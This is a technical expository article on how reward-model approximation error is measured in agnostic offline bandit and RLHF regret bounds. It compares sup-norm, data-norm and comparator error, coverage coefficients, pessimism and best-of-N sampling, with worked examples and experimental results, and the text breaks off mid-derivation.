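# Which norm measures reward approximation error in agnostic offline learning bounds

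## Reward error, coverage and three ways of measuring the error

In offline learning, an algorithm must learn how to act from an existing dataset, without being able to try actions and see the results. A common approach is to fit a reward function, which scores every possible action, and then pick a policy (a rule for acting) that does well by those scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that tunes language models toward responses people prefer, works this way.

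The learner chooses its reward function from a limited class, such as the functions that a neural network of a given size can represent. If no function in the class equals the true reward, some error remains however much data there is. Theorists call a guarantee agnostic when it allows for this error. Stating such a guarantee requires a measure of the error, which can be its largest value anywhere, its average over the data, or its average over the actions of some good policy. These measures can differ greatly for the same function, and the guarantees based on them differ accordingly.

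### The offline contextual bandit

Most of the theory discussed here uses a simple model, the contextual bandit. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language model alignment. A prompt x is drawn from a distribution ρ, and a policy π chooses a response a with probability π(a|x). The true reward r*(x, a), unknown to the learner, is the response's average quality. Nothing carries over from one prompt to the next, unlike in a Markov decision process, where an action also changes the situations that follow. The contextual bandit fits a language model because the whole response counts as one action.

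The responses in the dataset come from a reference policy π_ref, typically a language model after supervised fine-tuning. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest version, in which each record holds a prompt, a response and a noisy reward with mean r*(x, a). (Many real datasets hold only preferences between two responses, which cannot reveal a constant added to every reward at a prompt.) The learner also has a class F of candidate reward functions.

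Write E_π[g] for the average of a function g(x, a) when prompts come from ρ and responses from π. The value of a policy is its average true reward, J(π) = E_π[r*]. The learner ends up with a policy π̂, and its regret against a comparator policy π_comp is

J(π_comp) − J(π̂).

The comparator is often the optimal policy, but it can be any policy worth competing with, including π_ref itself. This freedom is useful because the data may contain almost no information about the optimal policy but plenty about a slightly worse one.

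### What more data can and cannot remove

The standard way to fit the reward is least squares, which picks the function f̂ in F with the smallest average squared error on the dataset. Estimation error arises because noise and chance in a finite dataset may make least squares pick the wrong member of F, and it shrinks as the data grow. Misspecification, also called approximation error, remains even with unlimited data because r* is not in F.

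The proof that Lee and colleagues give for finite classes shows the two side by side. With one response per prompt and n records, the mean squared error of f̂ on the data distribution is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2 × (smallest mean squared error in F) + K · log(|F|/δ) / n,

where |F| is the number of functions in the class and K depends on the noise and on the range of the rewards. Ten times the data cuts the second term to a tenth and does nothing to the first. If F contains r*, the first term is zero, and theorists call the problem realizable or well-specified. The norm question arises only when it is not zero.

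### Three norms for one error

For a function f in F, the error function g = f − r* has a value at every prompt and response. There are three natural ways to turn g into a single number.

The sup norm ‖g‖_∞ is the largest absolute value of g at any prompt and response. Minimizing it over the class gives the sup-norm error:

ε_inf = smallest over f in F of ‖f − r*‖_∞.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) adopts the sup norm because a bound of ε_inf in this norm means that some function in F is within ε_inf of the truth at every point. That function's error therefore stays small under any distribution the learner later faces.

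The data norm ‖g‖_data is the root-mean-square of g when responses come from π_ref, and the data-norm error is

ε_data = smallest over f in F of ‖f − r*‖_data.

Lee and colleagues work with the square of ε_data, which they write ε_aprx. Since a root-mean-square cannot exceed a maximum, ε_data is never larger than ε_inf, and it can be much smaller when points with large error are rare in the data.

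The comparator error is the average size of g on the responses of the comparator:

ε_comp(f) = E_comp|f − r*|,

with E_comp short for the average under π_comp. Here the function f has to be named. Minimizing over F would be possible on paper, but the minimizer might be a function that fits the data badly and that no learner would pick, so a small minimum would promise nothing about the policy the learner ends up with.

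### Coverage, and the step from one average to another

The data distribution and the comparator give different weights to the same responses. The density ratio w(x, a) = π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) converts one weighting into the other. A ratio of 100 means that π gives the response a hundred times as often as π_ref does. The coverage coefficient of π is the average of this ratio under π itself:

C(π) = E_π[w].

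It equals 1 when π is π_ref, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare in the data. For a policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt, it is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that π_ref gives that response.

C(π) is also one plus the chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref. That divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under π_ref. The ratio w has mean 1 under π_ref, and the average of w² under π_ref equals the average of w under π, so expanding the square gives C(π) − 1. (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) includes a factor of one half in the definition, so its divergence is half as large.) A stricter measure, C_inf, is the largest value of w. It is never below C(π), and according to the same paper, for softmax policies, which are exponentials of scores, C_inf can be exponentially large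 while C(π) stays nearly constant.

With these definitions, a short argument bounds the error under any policy by the error on the data. For any fixed error function g, with E_ref for the average under π_ref,

E_π|g| = E_ref[w · |g|] ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[g²] = √C(π) · ‖g‖_data.

The first equality rewrites the average under π as a weighted average over the data distribution. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the mean of a product by the product of the factors' root-mean-squares. The last equality uses E_ref[w²] = C(π) again. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) states the same inequality as a lemma for a single prompt, and Huang, Block and colleagues use it, up to a constant, for arbitrary error functions.

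The sup norm needs no such argument. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so

E_π|g| ≤ ‖g‖_∞

for every policy, with no coverage coefficient at all.

Both inequalities hold for each function separately, so one function's norm cannot be used to bound another's error. For example, a small sup norm for one member of F does not bound the error of a different member that the learner picked. Much of the difficulty in agnostic bounds comes from this restriction. Cauchy–Schwarz is tight only when |g| is proportional to w, so that the error is largest where the policy departs most from the data.

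### Two responses, two error functions

A small example with one prompt and two possible responses, a1 and a2, shows how much the measures can differ. The reference policy gives a1 with probability 0.99 and a2 with probability 0.01, and the comparator always gives a2. The comparator's coverage coefficient is C = 1/0.01 = 100, so √C = 10.

Consider two error functions. A is 0 on a1 and 0.5 on a2. B is 0.05 on both.

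| Error function | Error on a1 | Error on a2 | Data norm | Sup norm | Comparator error | √C × data norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A has a data norm of √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05, the same as B. A large test set drawn from π_ref would give both functions a mean squared error of 0.0025. Under the comparator, however, A is off by 0.5 and B by 0.05. The coverage bound gives 0.5 in both cases, which is exact for A and ten times too large for B. It can't be tighter for B because it depends only on the data norm and the coverage coefficient, which are the same for both functions.

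The sup norm is right in both rows here, but only because the comparator gives the response where A's error is largest. If the comparator always gave a1 instead, its coverage coefficient would be about 1.01 and A would have no comparator error. The coverage bound would then be about 0.05, while the sup norm would still be 0.5. Neither bound is better in general, because the coverage bound ignores how the error is spread over the responses and the sup norm ignores what the comparator does.

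### Where regret comes from

So far the comparator was the only policy in play, but the learner also has a policy of its own. Let f̂ be the fitted reward. Adding and subtracting its averages splits the regret into three parts:

J(π_comp) − J(π̂) = E_comp[r* − f̂] + (E_comp[f̂] − E_π̂[f̂]) + E_π̂[f̂ − r*].

If π̂ is greedy, meaning it always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, the middle part is zero or negative and can be dropped. The regret is then at most the error under the comparator plus the error under the learned policy. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the general version for Markov decision processes, where the errors add up over the steps of an episode. They call the comparator's error "intrinsic uncertainty" and the learned policy's error "spurious correlation".

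The comparator's part does harm when f̂ scores the comparator's responses too low, and the learned policy's part does harm when f̂ scores the learner's own choices too high. Error function A can cause either kind of harm. If the true rewards are 0.5 for a1 and 0.9 for a2, and the fit underrates a2 by 0.5, giving it 0.4, the greedy learner chooses a1 and loses 0.4 against a comparator that chooses a2. If the true rewards are instead 0.6 for a1 and 0.3 for a2, and the fit overrates a2 by 0.5, giving it 0.8, the greedy learner chooses a2 and loses 0.3 against a comparator that chooses a1. In this second case the data cover the comparator almost perfectly, and the loss comes entirely from the learner's own choice.

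This kind of error is more dangerous because the learner selects for it. When many responses have uncertain scores, the top one is likely to rank first partly because its score is too high. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this mechanism as a correlation between uncertainty and estimated value, which can make a poor and rarely seen action look better than the best one. The comparator's part of the error has no such bias because the comparator does not depend on the fit.

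In RLHF the result is called overoptimization, or reward hacking, meaning that the score under the reward model keeps rising while the true quality falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary overfitting. They describe the problem as counterfactual, because the dataset does not contain all the alternatives and the learner therefore cannot check what its new choices would have earned.

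Best-of-N sampling shows the effect in its simplest form. It draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest score. In the case above where the fit overrates a2, it returns a2 whenever a2 is among the N draws. Its regret against always giving a1 is therefore 0.3 × (1 − 0.99^N), so more computation makes the answer worse: the regret is 0.003 for one draw, about 0.03 for ten and about 0.19 for a hundred. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. Their upper bound on the regret contains a term that grows like the square root of N times the reward model's root-mean-square error, and they construct problems where the regret grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors. They also observed the effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

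### What pessimism removes

The learned policy's part is hard to bound in advance because nobody knows which policy the learner will choose. If γ is an upper bound on the data norm of f̂ − r*, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds this part by γ√C(π̂), so a guarantee that holds for any choice must allow for the worst-covered policy the learner might pick. Theorists call this all-policy concentrability. A guarantee with single-policy concentrability depends only on the coverage of the comparator.

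Pessimism is the usual way to get from the first to the second. The learner gives each policy a penalized value,

L(π) = E_π[f̂] − γ√C(π),

and chooses the policy for which it is largest. By Cauchy–Schwarz the true value J(π) is at least L(π), for every policy at once. Therefore

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π_comp) ≥ J(π_comp) − 2γ√C(π_comp).

The bound no longer depends on the coverage of the learned policy. Lee and colleagues prove a slightly sharper form, with C − 1 in place of C, for optimal comparators and for rewards that differ from F only by a term that depends on the prompt. In their version, the greedy learner's regret is at most 2γ√(C_all − 1), where C_all is computed from the worst-covered response among those that some function in F ranks first. The pessimistic learner's regret is at most 2γ√(C(π_comp) − 1).

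In the two-response example with γ = 0.05, the learner chooses between always giving a1 and always giving a2, with penalties of about 0.05 and 0.5 respectively. When the fit overrates a2, the penalized values are 0.55 for a1 and 0.3 for a2, so the learner picks a1 and has no regret. When the fit underrates a2, the values are 0.45 and −0.1, so the learner again picks a1 and loses the same 0.4 as the greedy learner. Pessimism corrects for overestimates, but it cannot help the learner find a good response that the data barely cover and the fit scores too low. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound for linear Markov decision processes showing that no method can eliminate the comparator's part.

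The tabular method in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) keeps a separate average for every prompt-response pair and penalizes pairs with few records. That penalty can shrink toward zero as records accumulate, because a table of separate averages has no approximation error. When F is restricted and misspecified, γ must also cover the approximation error, or L(π) is no longer a valid lower limit. Lee and colleagues note that the learner then needs an upper bound on ε_data before it starts, as well as knowledge of π_ref, and that the bound available without special knowledge may be far too crude to help.

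### Three quantities called "reward error"

The inequalities above treat f̂ as given. Papers differ on what kind of function f̂ is, and they use similar words and symbols for at least three different quantities.

The best error achievable in F is ε_data, or ε_inf if the paper uses the sup norm, as *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) does. It depends on F, the true reward and, for ε_data, the distributions ρ and π_ref, but not on any dataset or training run.

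Another quantity is the error of the function that least squares converges to with unlimited data. On the data distribution this equals ε_data, because least squares minimizes that error in the limit. On other distributions it can be very different from the error of the best function in the class. Let F contain just two functions, r* + A and r* + B, and reduce A's error on a2 from 0.5 to 0.499. The data norm of A is now 0.0499, slightly below B's 0.05, so with enough data least squares selects r* + A. Its comparator error is 0.499, although F contains a function whose error is 0.05 everywhere. Amortila and colleagues use the same construction to study least squares in general, with one function whose error is spread evenly and another whose error is concentrated in a region that is rare in training and common in deployment. So even when F contains a function with small error, least squares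 can return one with large comparator error. *Taming the Monster Every Context* uses one symbol for the approximating function in F and another for the function the regression returns.

The remaining quantity is the error of one trained model. Huang, Block and colleagues take a reward model as given and define ε_RM²(x) as its mean squared error at prompt x over responses from π_ref. They acknowledge that this may not be the tightest measure of reward error, but call it arguably the most common one. For a model inside F, the average of ε_RM² over prompts is at least ε_data². Because ε_RM² combines every source of training error, including noise, too little data, a class that is too small and an optimizer that stopped early, a regret bound in terms of ε_RM has the same form whether or not F contains r*. Determining how much of the error more data would remove requires a separate analysis of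 the training step.

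## Measuring reward error on the data distribution

The plainest argument for the data norm is that least squares minimizes it. Write r for the noisy reward in a record. The noise averages to zero at every prompt and response, so the expected squared loss of a function f is

E_ref[(f − r)²] = noise variance + ‖f − r*‖_data².

Because the noise variance does not depend on f, ranking candidate functions by squared loss is the same as ranking them by data norm. A learner can do this on held-out records without knowing r*. This method does not work for the sup norm, because the largest error may be on a response that is not in the sample.

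The data norm also requires no assumption about unseen responses. Suppose π_ref never gives a certain response. Changing that response's true reward does not affect ε_data, but it can raise ε_inf as far as the range of the rewards allows. Lee and colleagues set 1/0 = ∞, so a policy that relies on the unseen response has an infinite coverage coefficient, C(π), and the bound gives no guarantee for it. The data norm thus measures how well the function fits separately from how far a policy strays from the data, which the sup norm mixes together. C(π) measures the latter, and anyone who knows π and π_ref can compute it without knowing any rewards.

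The remaining argument comes from statistical learning theory, which has studied averages over the data distribution for decades. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, summarizes the classical result for classification. An agnostic learner must do nearly as well as the best predictor in its class, whatever distribution the data come from. This is possible exactly when the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, is finite. Picking the predictor that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample is then optimal up to logarithmic factors.

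Li asks how much of this theory applies to reinforcement learning, where a learner must also explore and account for its own future errors. Fitting a reward to a fixed bandit dataset requires neither. It is ordinary supervised learning with squared loss instead of a count of mistakes, so the existing theory covers the regression, and only the step from a fitted reward to a policy needs a new argument.

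### From the largest error to a weighted average

This way of measuring error is older than RLHF. Dynamic programming computes how good each situation is from the values of the situations that can follow it, and in large problems it has to approximate those values. The standard guarantees bounded the resulting policy's loss by the largest approximation error in any situation. Rémi Munos pointed out in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003) that regression methods minimize a weighted squared error, so the theorems relied on a quantity the algorithms did not control. He proved bounds in weighted quadratic norms for policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In *Performance Bounds in L_p-norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (2007), he did the same for value iteration, which updates the values directly.

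The weighted bounds have an extra coefficient that compares the distribution of future situations with the distribution used for the regression. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) replaced the largest density ratio in this coefficient with the average of the squared ratio. In the bandit, the same step leads from C_inf to C(π), since C(π) is the average of w² under π_ref. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) examined which assumptions about coverage and function classes are needed to learn from fixed data. Lee and colleagues credit Chen and Jiang with an early version of a restriction that counts only the responses that some function in F could rank first.

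### What the regression step delivers

The bound on the squared error of the least-squares fit has a 2 in front of ε_data², although least squares reaches ε_data² itself in the limit of unlimited data. The proof by Lee and colleagues shows where the 2 comes from. Let R be the amount by which the fit's mean squared error exceeds the smallest in F, and let v be the estimation scale, which falls in proportion to 1/n. With high probability, and leaving out a smaller term,

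R ≤ 4√(v · (R + 2ε_data²)).

The misspecification appears under the root because two functions that both miss the truth can lie far apart, which makes sampling noise more likely to favor the worse one. Splitting the root gives R ≤ (R + 2ε_data²)/3 + 12v, which rearranges to R ≤ ε_data² + 18v. Adding the best function's error, ε_data², bounds the total error by 2ε_data² + 18v.

The coefficient of two on the approximation error allows the estimation term to shrink as fast as 1/n. Lee and colleagues cite a known result that least squares over an arbitrary finite class cannot achieve both this fast rate and a coefficient of one. Audibert's star estimator can achieve both, and Lee and colleagues extend it to datasets with several responses per prompt.

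For linear classes, where f is a weighted sum of known features, Lee and colleagues prove a bound for least squares with a coefficient of exactly one and further terms that vanish as the number of prompts grows. Even this bound includes a worst-case quantity, the largest product of error and feature size, which the data norm cannot control. However, this quantity is divided by the square of the number of prompts, so it soon becomes negligible.

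### The density-ratio penalty

Suppose the regression guarantees that ‖f̂ − r*‖_data ≤ γ with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, by the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the penalized value L(π) = E_π[f̂] − γ√C(π) is a lower bound on J(π), and the policy π̂ that maximizes it has regret at most 2γ√C(π_comp).

A single event, the accuracy of one regression, makes the lower bound valid for all policies at once. The learner needs no separate statistical argument for each policy, even when it chooses among infinitely many. It does not have to name a comparator in advance either, because the same π̂ satisfies

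J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2γ√C(π) for every π.

A mediocre policy that the data cover well may give a stronger guarantee here than an excellent policy that they barely cover.

The approximation error enters through γ. With one response per prompt, the regression bound allows γ² = 2ε_data² + K · log(|F|/δ)/n, and since the root of a sum is at most the sum of the roots,

regret ≤ 2√2 · ε_data · √C(π_comp) + 2√(K · C(π_comp) · log(|F|/δ)/n).

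With unlimited data, only the first term remains. For ε_data = 0.05, it is about 0.28 for a comparator with coverage 4 and about 1.4 for one with coverage 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound of 1.4 is vacuous.

Lee and colleagues sharpen √C to √(C − 1) by centering, which means subtracting from each function its average over π_ref's responses to the same prompt. Centering leaves the differences between responses intact, so it does not affect which response is best. The centered error Δ averages to zero under π_ref at each prompt, and hence

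E_π[Δ] = E_ref[(w − 1) · Δ].

Cauchy–Schwarz now yields the root-mean-square of w − 1, which is √(C(π) − 1). Lee and colleagues state the result for deterministic policies, but the argument also works for randomized ones. If the comparator is π_ref, then C = 1, so the penalized policy is never worse than the policy that produced the data.

For the greedy learner, Lee and colleagues bound the loss at each prompt by twice the largest centered error among the responses that some function in F ranks first. The error on a single response is at most √(1/π_ref(a|x) − 1) times the root-mean-square error at that prompt, so the least likely of these responses under π_ref determines the bound. The proof needs the optimal response to be among them, so Lee and colleagues assume that r* differs from some function in F only by a term that depends on the prompt. The pessimistic argument does not use this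 assumption. Under more general misspecification, every function in F may rank some other response above the optimal one, and the coefficient for the greedy learner would then have to include the comparator's responses as well.

### The same penalty at inference time

The penalty γ√C(π) is awkward for a language model that answers one prompt at a time, since C(π) is an average over all prompts and sits under a root. A penalty proportional to C(π) can be applied prompt by prompt. For any β > 0,

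γ√C(π) ≤ ½βC(π) + γ²/(2β),

so a learner that maximizes E_π[f̂] − ½βC(π) still controls its own overestimates. Repeating the earlier argument with this penalty gives

regret ≤ γ√C(π_comp) + ½βC(π_comp) + γ²/(2β).

A small β makes the learner more sensitive to errors in the fit, while a large β keeps it too close to π_ref. With β = γ/√C(π_comp), the three terms sum to 2γ√C(π_comp), which is the earlier bound.

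Huang, Block and colleagues prove the same three-term bound, up to constants, for an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. They work at a single prompt x with a trained reward model r̂, whose error ε_RM(x) takes the role of γ. The policy that maximizes the penalized value has a simple form:

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · max{0, (r̂(x, a) − λ(x))/β},

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ(x) drop out, and the rest gain weight in proportion to their margin above it.

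The algorithm approximates this policy by sampling. It draws N responses from π_ref and finds the threshold at which their weights average to one. It then draws a fresh set and returns the first response that passes a random test, which responses with higher weights are more likely to pass. If none passes, it returns one more draw.

In the earlier two-response case, the fit scores the rare response a2 at 0.8 instead of 0.3. With β = 0.05, the threshold is 0.552 and the policy gives a2 about 5% of the time. Its regret against always giving a1 is about 0.015, and the algorithm's regret approaches this value as it draws more samples. The regret of best-of-N is about 0.19 after a hundred draws and approaches 0.3 with more.

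#### How best-of-N compares

For best-of-N, Huang, Block and colleagues prove that once N is large enough compared with C(π_comp), the regret is at most of order

R_max · C(π_comp) · log(R_max/ε_RM)/N + √N · ε_RM,

where rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The first term reflects the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the comparator's response, and it falls with N. The second is the cost of overoptimization, which rises with N.

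The best compromise is N of roughly (R_max · C(π_comp)/ε_RM)^(2/3), which gives regret of order (R_max · C(π_comp) · ε_RM²)^(1/3), up to logarithms. This regret shrinks like ε_RM^(2/3), and Huang, Block and colleagues construct problems where best-of-N can do no better for any N. InferenceTimePessimism achieves regret of √C(π_comp) · ε_RM, which matches their lower bound for all algorithms up to a constant. With ε_RM = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for InferenceTimePessimism.

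Best-of-N recovers the better rate when C_inf, the largest density ratio, is also moderate. With N near C_inf, its regret is of order √C_inf · ε_RM, up to logarithmic factors. In best-of-N, N controls both the search for good responses and the exposure to errors, whereas the pessimistic algorithm uses β to limit that exposure.

The better rate requires more computation. InferenceTimePessimism needs on the order of √C(π_comp) · R_max/ε_RM draws, while the number for tuned best-of-N grows only like ε_RM^(−2/3). Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that any algorithm restricted to sampling from π_ref and scoring the samples needs about 1/ε_RM draws to reach the optimal regret. The best β depends on C(π_comp) and ε_RM, which a user may not know, but best-of-N could not match the pessimistic rate even if both were known.

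#### What the experiments found

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both algorithms on GSM8K, on college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and on 512 problems from MATH, a harder mathematics set. For each question they generated about 20,000 responses from a base model and resampled from that pool. The base models had 2 to 7 billion parameters. The true reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The reward models OASST, GEMMA-RM, LLAMA-RM and ARMO-RM scored the responses.

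For N = 8,192, the percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model, Mistral-7B, were as follows (with standard errors).

| Task and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | +4.2 ± 1.8 | +25.4 ± 1.9 | +57.3 ± 1.8 | +53.2 ± 1.8 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −12.1 ± 2.0 | +22.5 ± 2.1 | +58.3 ± 1.9 | +63.7 ± 1.8 |
| MATH, pessimism | +10.3 ± 6.5 | +46.2 ± 8.4 | +129.6 ± 11.6 | +91.4 ± 9.4 |
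| MATH, best-of-N | −20.1 ± 8.3 | +47.5 ± 9.1 | +133.1 ± 12.2 | +102.1 ± 10.3 |

Best-of-N failed as predicted with OASST, the smallest of the four reward models. Selecting from thousands of responses by OASST's scores made Mistral-7B less accurate than no selection, while the pessimistic algorithm kept a small gain. Llama-3-3B behaved the same way on GSM8K, with +5.2% for pessimism and −4.4% for best-of-N. Results differed with the stronger reward models. On GSM8K with ARMO-RM, best-of-N beat pessimism by about ten points, a gap far larger than the standard errors.

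The comparison also favors pessimism somewhat, because the table uses the best β for each setting but a fixed N for best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly when N was well chosen. They suspect that right-or-wrong rewards are the reason. If π_ref is correct with probability p, the policy that samples from π_ref until the answer is correct has density ratio 1/p on every correct response. C and C_inf are then equal, and best-of-N is already close to optimal in theory. The researchers expect a larger gap on tasks where the reward depends on the reasoning as well as the final answer, and they leave these tasks to future work.

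### Small error, large regret

Regret can be large even when the reward error is small on the training distribution, as with error function A. More generally, suppose f̂ is exact except on one response, which π_ref gives with probability p and f̂ overrates by s. The data norm of the error is then s√p, so a norm of γ, however small, allows an error of 1 on a response with p = γ². For example, a mean squared error of 0.0001 allows an error of 1 on a response that appears once in ten thousand draws, and a greedy learner may choose that response.

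Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed level of error there are data distributions under which the mismatch occurs. Both results hold because how low the error must be depends on the data distribution. If π_ref gives every response at least probability p_min, the greedy learner's regret is at most 2γ/√p_min, so a small enough γ guarantees low regret. This guarantee is of little use for language models, because a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

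Good coverage of the comparator is not enough by itself to control regret, because the coverage condition has to match how the learner chooses its policy. In the construction that Huang, Block and colleagues use to show that best-of-N degrades, the comparator's coverage coefficient is constant up to logarithmic factors, but the regret still grows like √N · ε_RM.

| Learner | What the data must cover | Regret, with data-norm error γ |
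|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Every response that some function in F ranks first, including the optimal one | 2γ√(C_all − 1) |
| Best-of-N, N tuned | The comparator, on average | Order (C · γ²)^(1/3), up to logarithms |
| Best-of-N, N tuned | The comparator, at its largest density ratio | Order γ√C_inf, up to logarithms |
| Pessimistic | The comparator, on average | 2γ√C |

Whether average coverage is a realistic assumption depends on the comparator. A policy that always returns one particular 100-token answer has a very large coverage coefficient, because π_ref almost never produces that exact text. A policy that samples from π_ref until it gets a correct answer has a coefficient of only 1/p at each prompt, where p is the probability that π_ref answers correctly, however many ways there are to phrase the answer. If π_ref is right one time in ten, the coefficient is 10. The density-ratio bounds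 are therefore much more informative for comparators that spread their probability over many good responses than for those that pick a single best one.

Even when coverage is good, the function with the smallest data-norm error may rank the responses wrongly. Lee and colleagues construct such a case with two equally common prompts and two responses. In a numerical version, the rewards of a1 and a2 are 0.8 and 0.6 at an easy prompt, and 0.2 and 0 at a hard one, so a1 is better by 0.2 at both. The data policy gives a1 a quarter of the time at the easy prompt and three quarters of the time at the hard one, so a2 appears mostly where rewards are higher. F contains two functions that ignore the prompt. One scores a1 at 0.2 and a2 at 0, which preserves the true difference, and has a mean squared error of 0.18. The other uses the average observed rewards, 0.35 for a1 and 0.45 for a2, which ranks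 a2 higher, and has a mean squared error of 0.0675.

With enough data, least squares picks the second function, and the greedy learner always gives a2 and loses 0.2. The density-ratio penalty cannot correct the choice between always giving a1 and always giving a2, since both policies have a coverage coefficient of about 2.7. The loss is within the greedy bound, which allows a regret of about 0.9 for an error this large. But the first function would have given the optimal policy despite its larger data-norm error, because its error shifts the rewards of both responses equally. Regression on reward differences within each prompt ignores such shifts.

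Coverage conditions limit the effect of misspecification but do not remove it. With a coverage coefficient of 100, the estimation term of the pessimistic bound requires a hundred times as many records for the same guarantee. The coefficient also multiplies ε_data by ten in the approximation term, an effect called misspecification amplification, which more records cannot reduce. Within the density-ratio bound, the approximation term shrinks only if the learner uses a class that fits the rewards better, data from a policy closer to the comparator, or a comparator closer to the data.

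## Measuring reward error at its worst point

A sup-norm bound on reward error holds under every policy, so it needs no coverage coefficient. Suppose f̄ in F is within ε_inf of r* at every prompt and response. A greedy learner that used f̄ as its reward would have regret of at most 2ε_inf, however poorly the data cover the comparator's choices or the learner's.

Amortila and colleagues argue for the sup norm in regression under covariate shift, where the input distribution changes between training and deployment but the target function stays the same. In the bandit, the training inputs are responses from π_ref, the test inputs are responses from another policy π, and the target function is r*. An adversary may choose any test distribution whose density ratio to the training distribution never exceeds C_inf, and the learner has no information about that choice. A greedy learner is in a similar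 position because its policy, and therefore its test distribution, depends on the fitted reward.

They also point out that approximation theory, which studies how closely a class such as neural networks can match a given function, usually states its results in the sup norm. These results can be used directly in a regret bound. For example, suppose the reward depends on one number between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L times any change in that number. A table that divides the interval into k equal cells, with one value per cell, can match the reward to within L/(2k) everywhere. This gives ε_inf ≤ L/(2k) before anyone collects data, whatever π_ref is.

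### Least squares still amplifies the error

Measuring the error in the sup norm does not remove the multiplier by itself, because the learner does not know which function is f̄. Least squares looks for a small error on the data and may return a different function. For rewards and functions between 0 and 1, Amortila and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ its squared error under π satisfies

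E_π[(f̂ − r*)²] ≤ C_inf · (3ε_inf² + 56 · log(|F|/δ)/(3n)).

The expression in parentheses bounds the squared error on the data distribution. Changing from that distribution to π multiplies the error by at most C_inf, the largest density ratio. The smaller coefficient C(π) is enough to bound the average absolute error, by Cauchy–Schwarz, but it is not enough for the average squared error. With unlimited data, least squares fits the data distribution at least as well as f̄ does, so the bound falls to C_inf · ε_inf².

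A better proof could not remove the factor C_inf. Whenever √C_inf · ε_inf is at most one half, Amortila and colleagues construct a class of two functions for which least squares has squared test error arbitrarily close to C_inf · ε_inf², even with unlimited data. One function is off by ε_inf everywhere. The other is exact except in a region with probability 1/C_inf under the data distribution, where it is off by slightly less than √C_inf · ε_inf. Least squares selects the second function because it has the smaller error on the data. The test distribution puts all its weight on the region where that function is wrong.

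The earlier class of r* + A and r* + B is an instance of this construction with C_inf = 100 and ε_inf = 0.05, if A's error on a2 is reduced to 0.499 to break the tie. Least squares then selects r* + A, whose squared error under the comparator is 0.249, just below C_inf · ε_inf² = 0.25. The squared error of r* + B under the comparator is 0.0025.

#### Other ways of fitting the reward

The star estimator improves the constant in front of ε_data² but does not solve this problem. It can return a mixture of two functions in F, and when A and B tie exactly, the mixture with the smallest error on the data weights them equally. This mixture has an error of 0.275 on a2, so its squared error under the comparator is about 0.076, which is less than A's but thirty times B's. Amortila and colleagues calculate that, in general, this method has a squared error of ¼(√C_inf + 1)² · ε_inf² on their construction.

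Another method minimizes the largest error on the sample, but it can fail when rewards are noisy. Suppose a response earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so that its true reward is 0.25, and F contains the constants 0.25 and 0.5. Once both outcomes have appeared, the largest gap between prediction and outcome is 0.75 for the constant 0.25 and 0.5 for the constant 0.5. The method therefore picks the wrong constant, no matter how much more data it gets. Amortila and colleagues expect the method to avoid amplification only under strong assumptions about the noise.

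Reweighting is a common remedy for covariate shift. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) weights each record by the density ratio between the target and source distributions. For the comparator that always gives a2, the weights are 0 on a1 and 100 on a2, so weighted least squares chooses B. But reweighting requires knowing the target policy before fitting. If the comparator always gave a1, the weighted fit would choose A, which is exact on a1, and a greedy learner might then choose an overrated a2.

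Liu and Guo also study a milder kind of misspecification, in which r* lies outside a kernel space (a class of functions built from a measure of similarity between inputs) but functions in the space can come arbitrarily close to r*. Their estimator therefore converges to r* as the data grow, whereas the error ε_inf does not shrink with more data.

#### When least squares is safe

How much least squares amplifies the error also depends on the class. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Maran and Szepesvári for linear classes, in which the amplification factor is the Lebesgue constant Λ. This constant is the largest factor by which a function's sup norm can grow when the function is replaced by its best least-squares approximation in the class.

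The reason is short. P leaves f̄ unchanged because f̄ is already in the class, so

P(r*) − r* = P(r* − f̄) − (r* − f̄),

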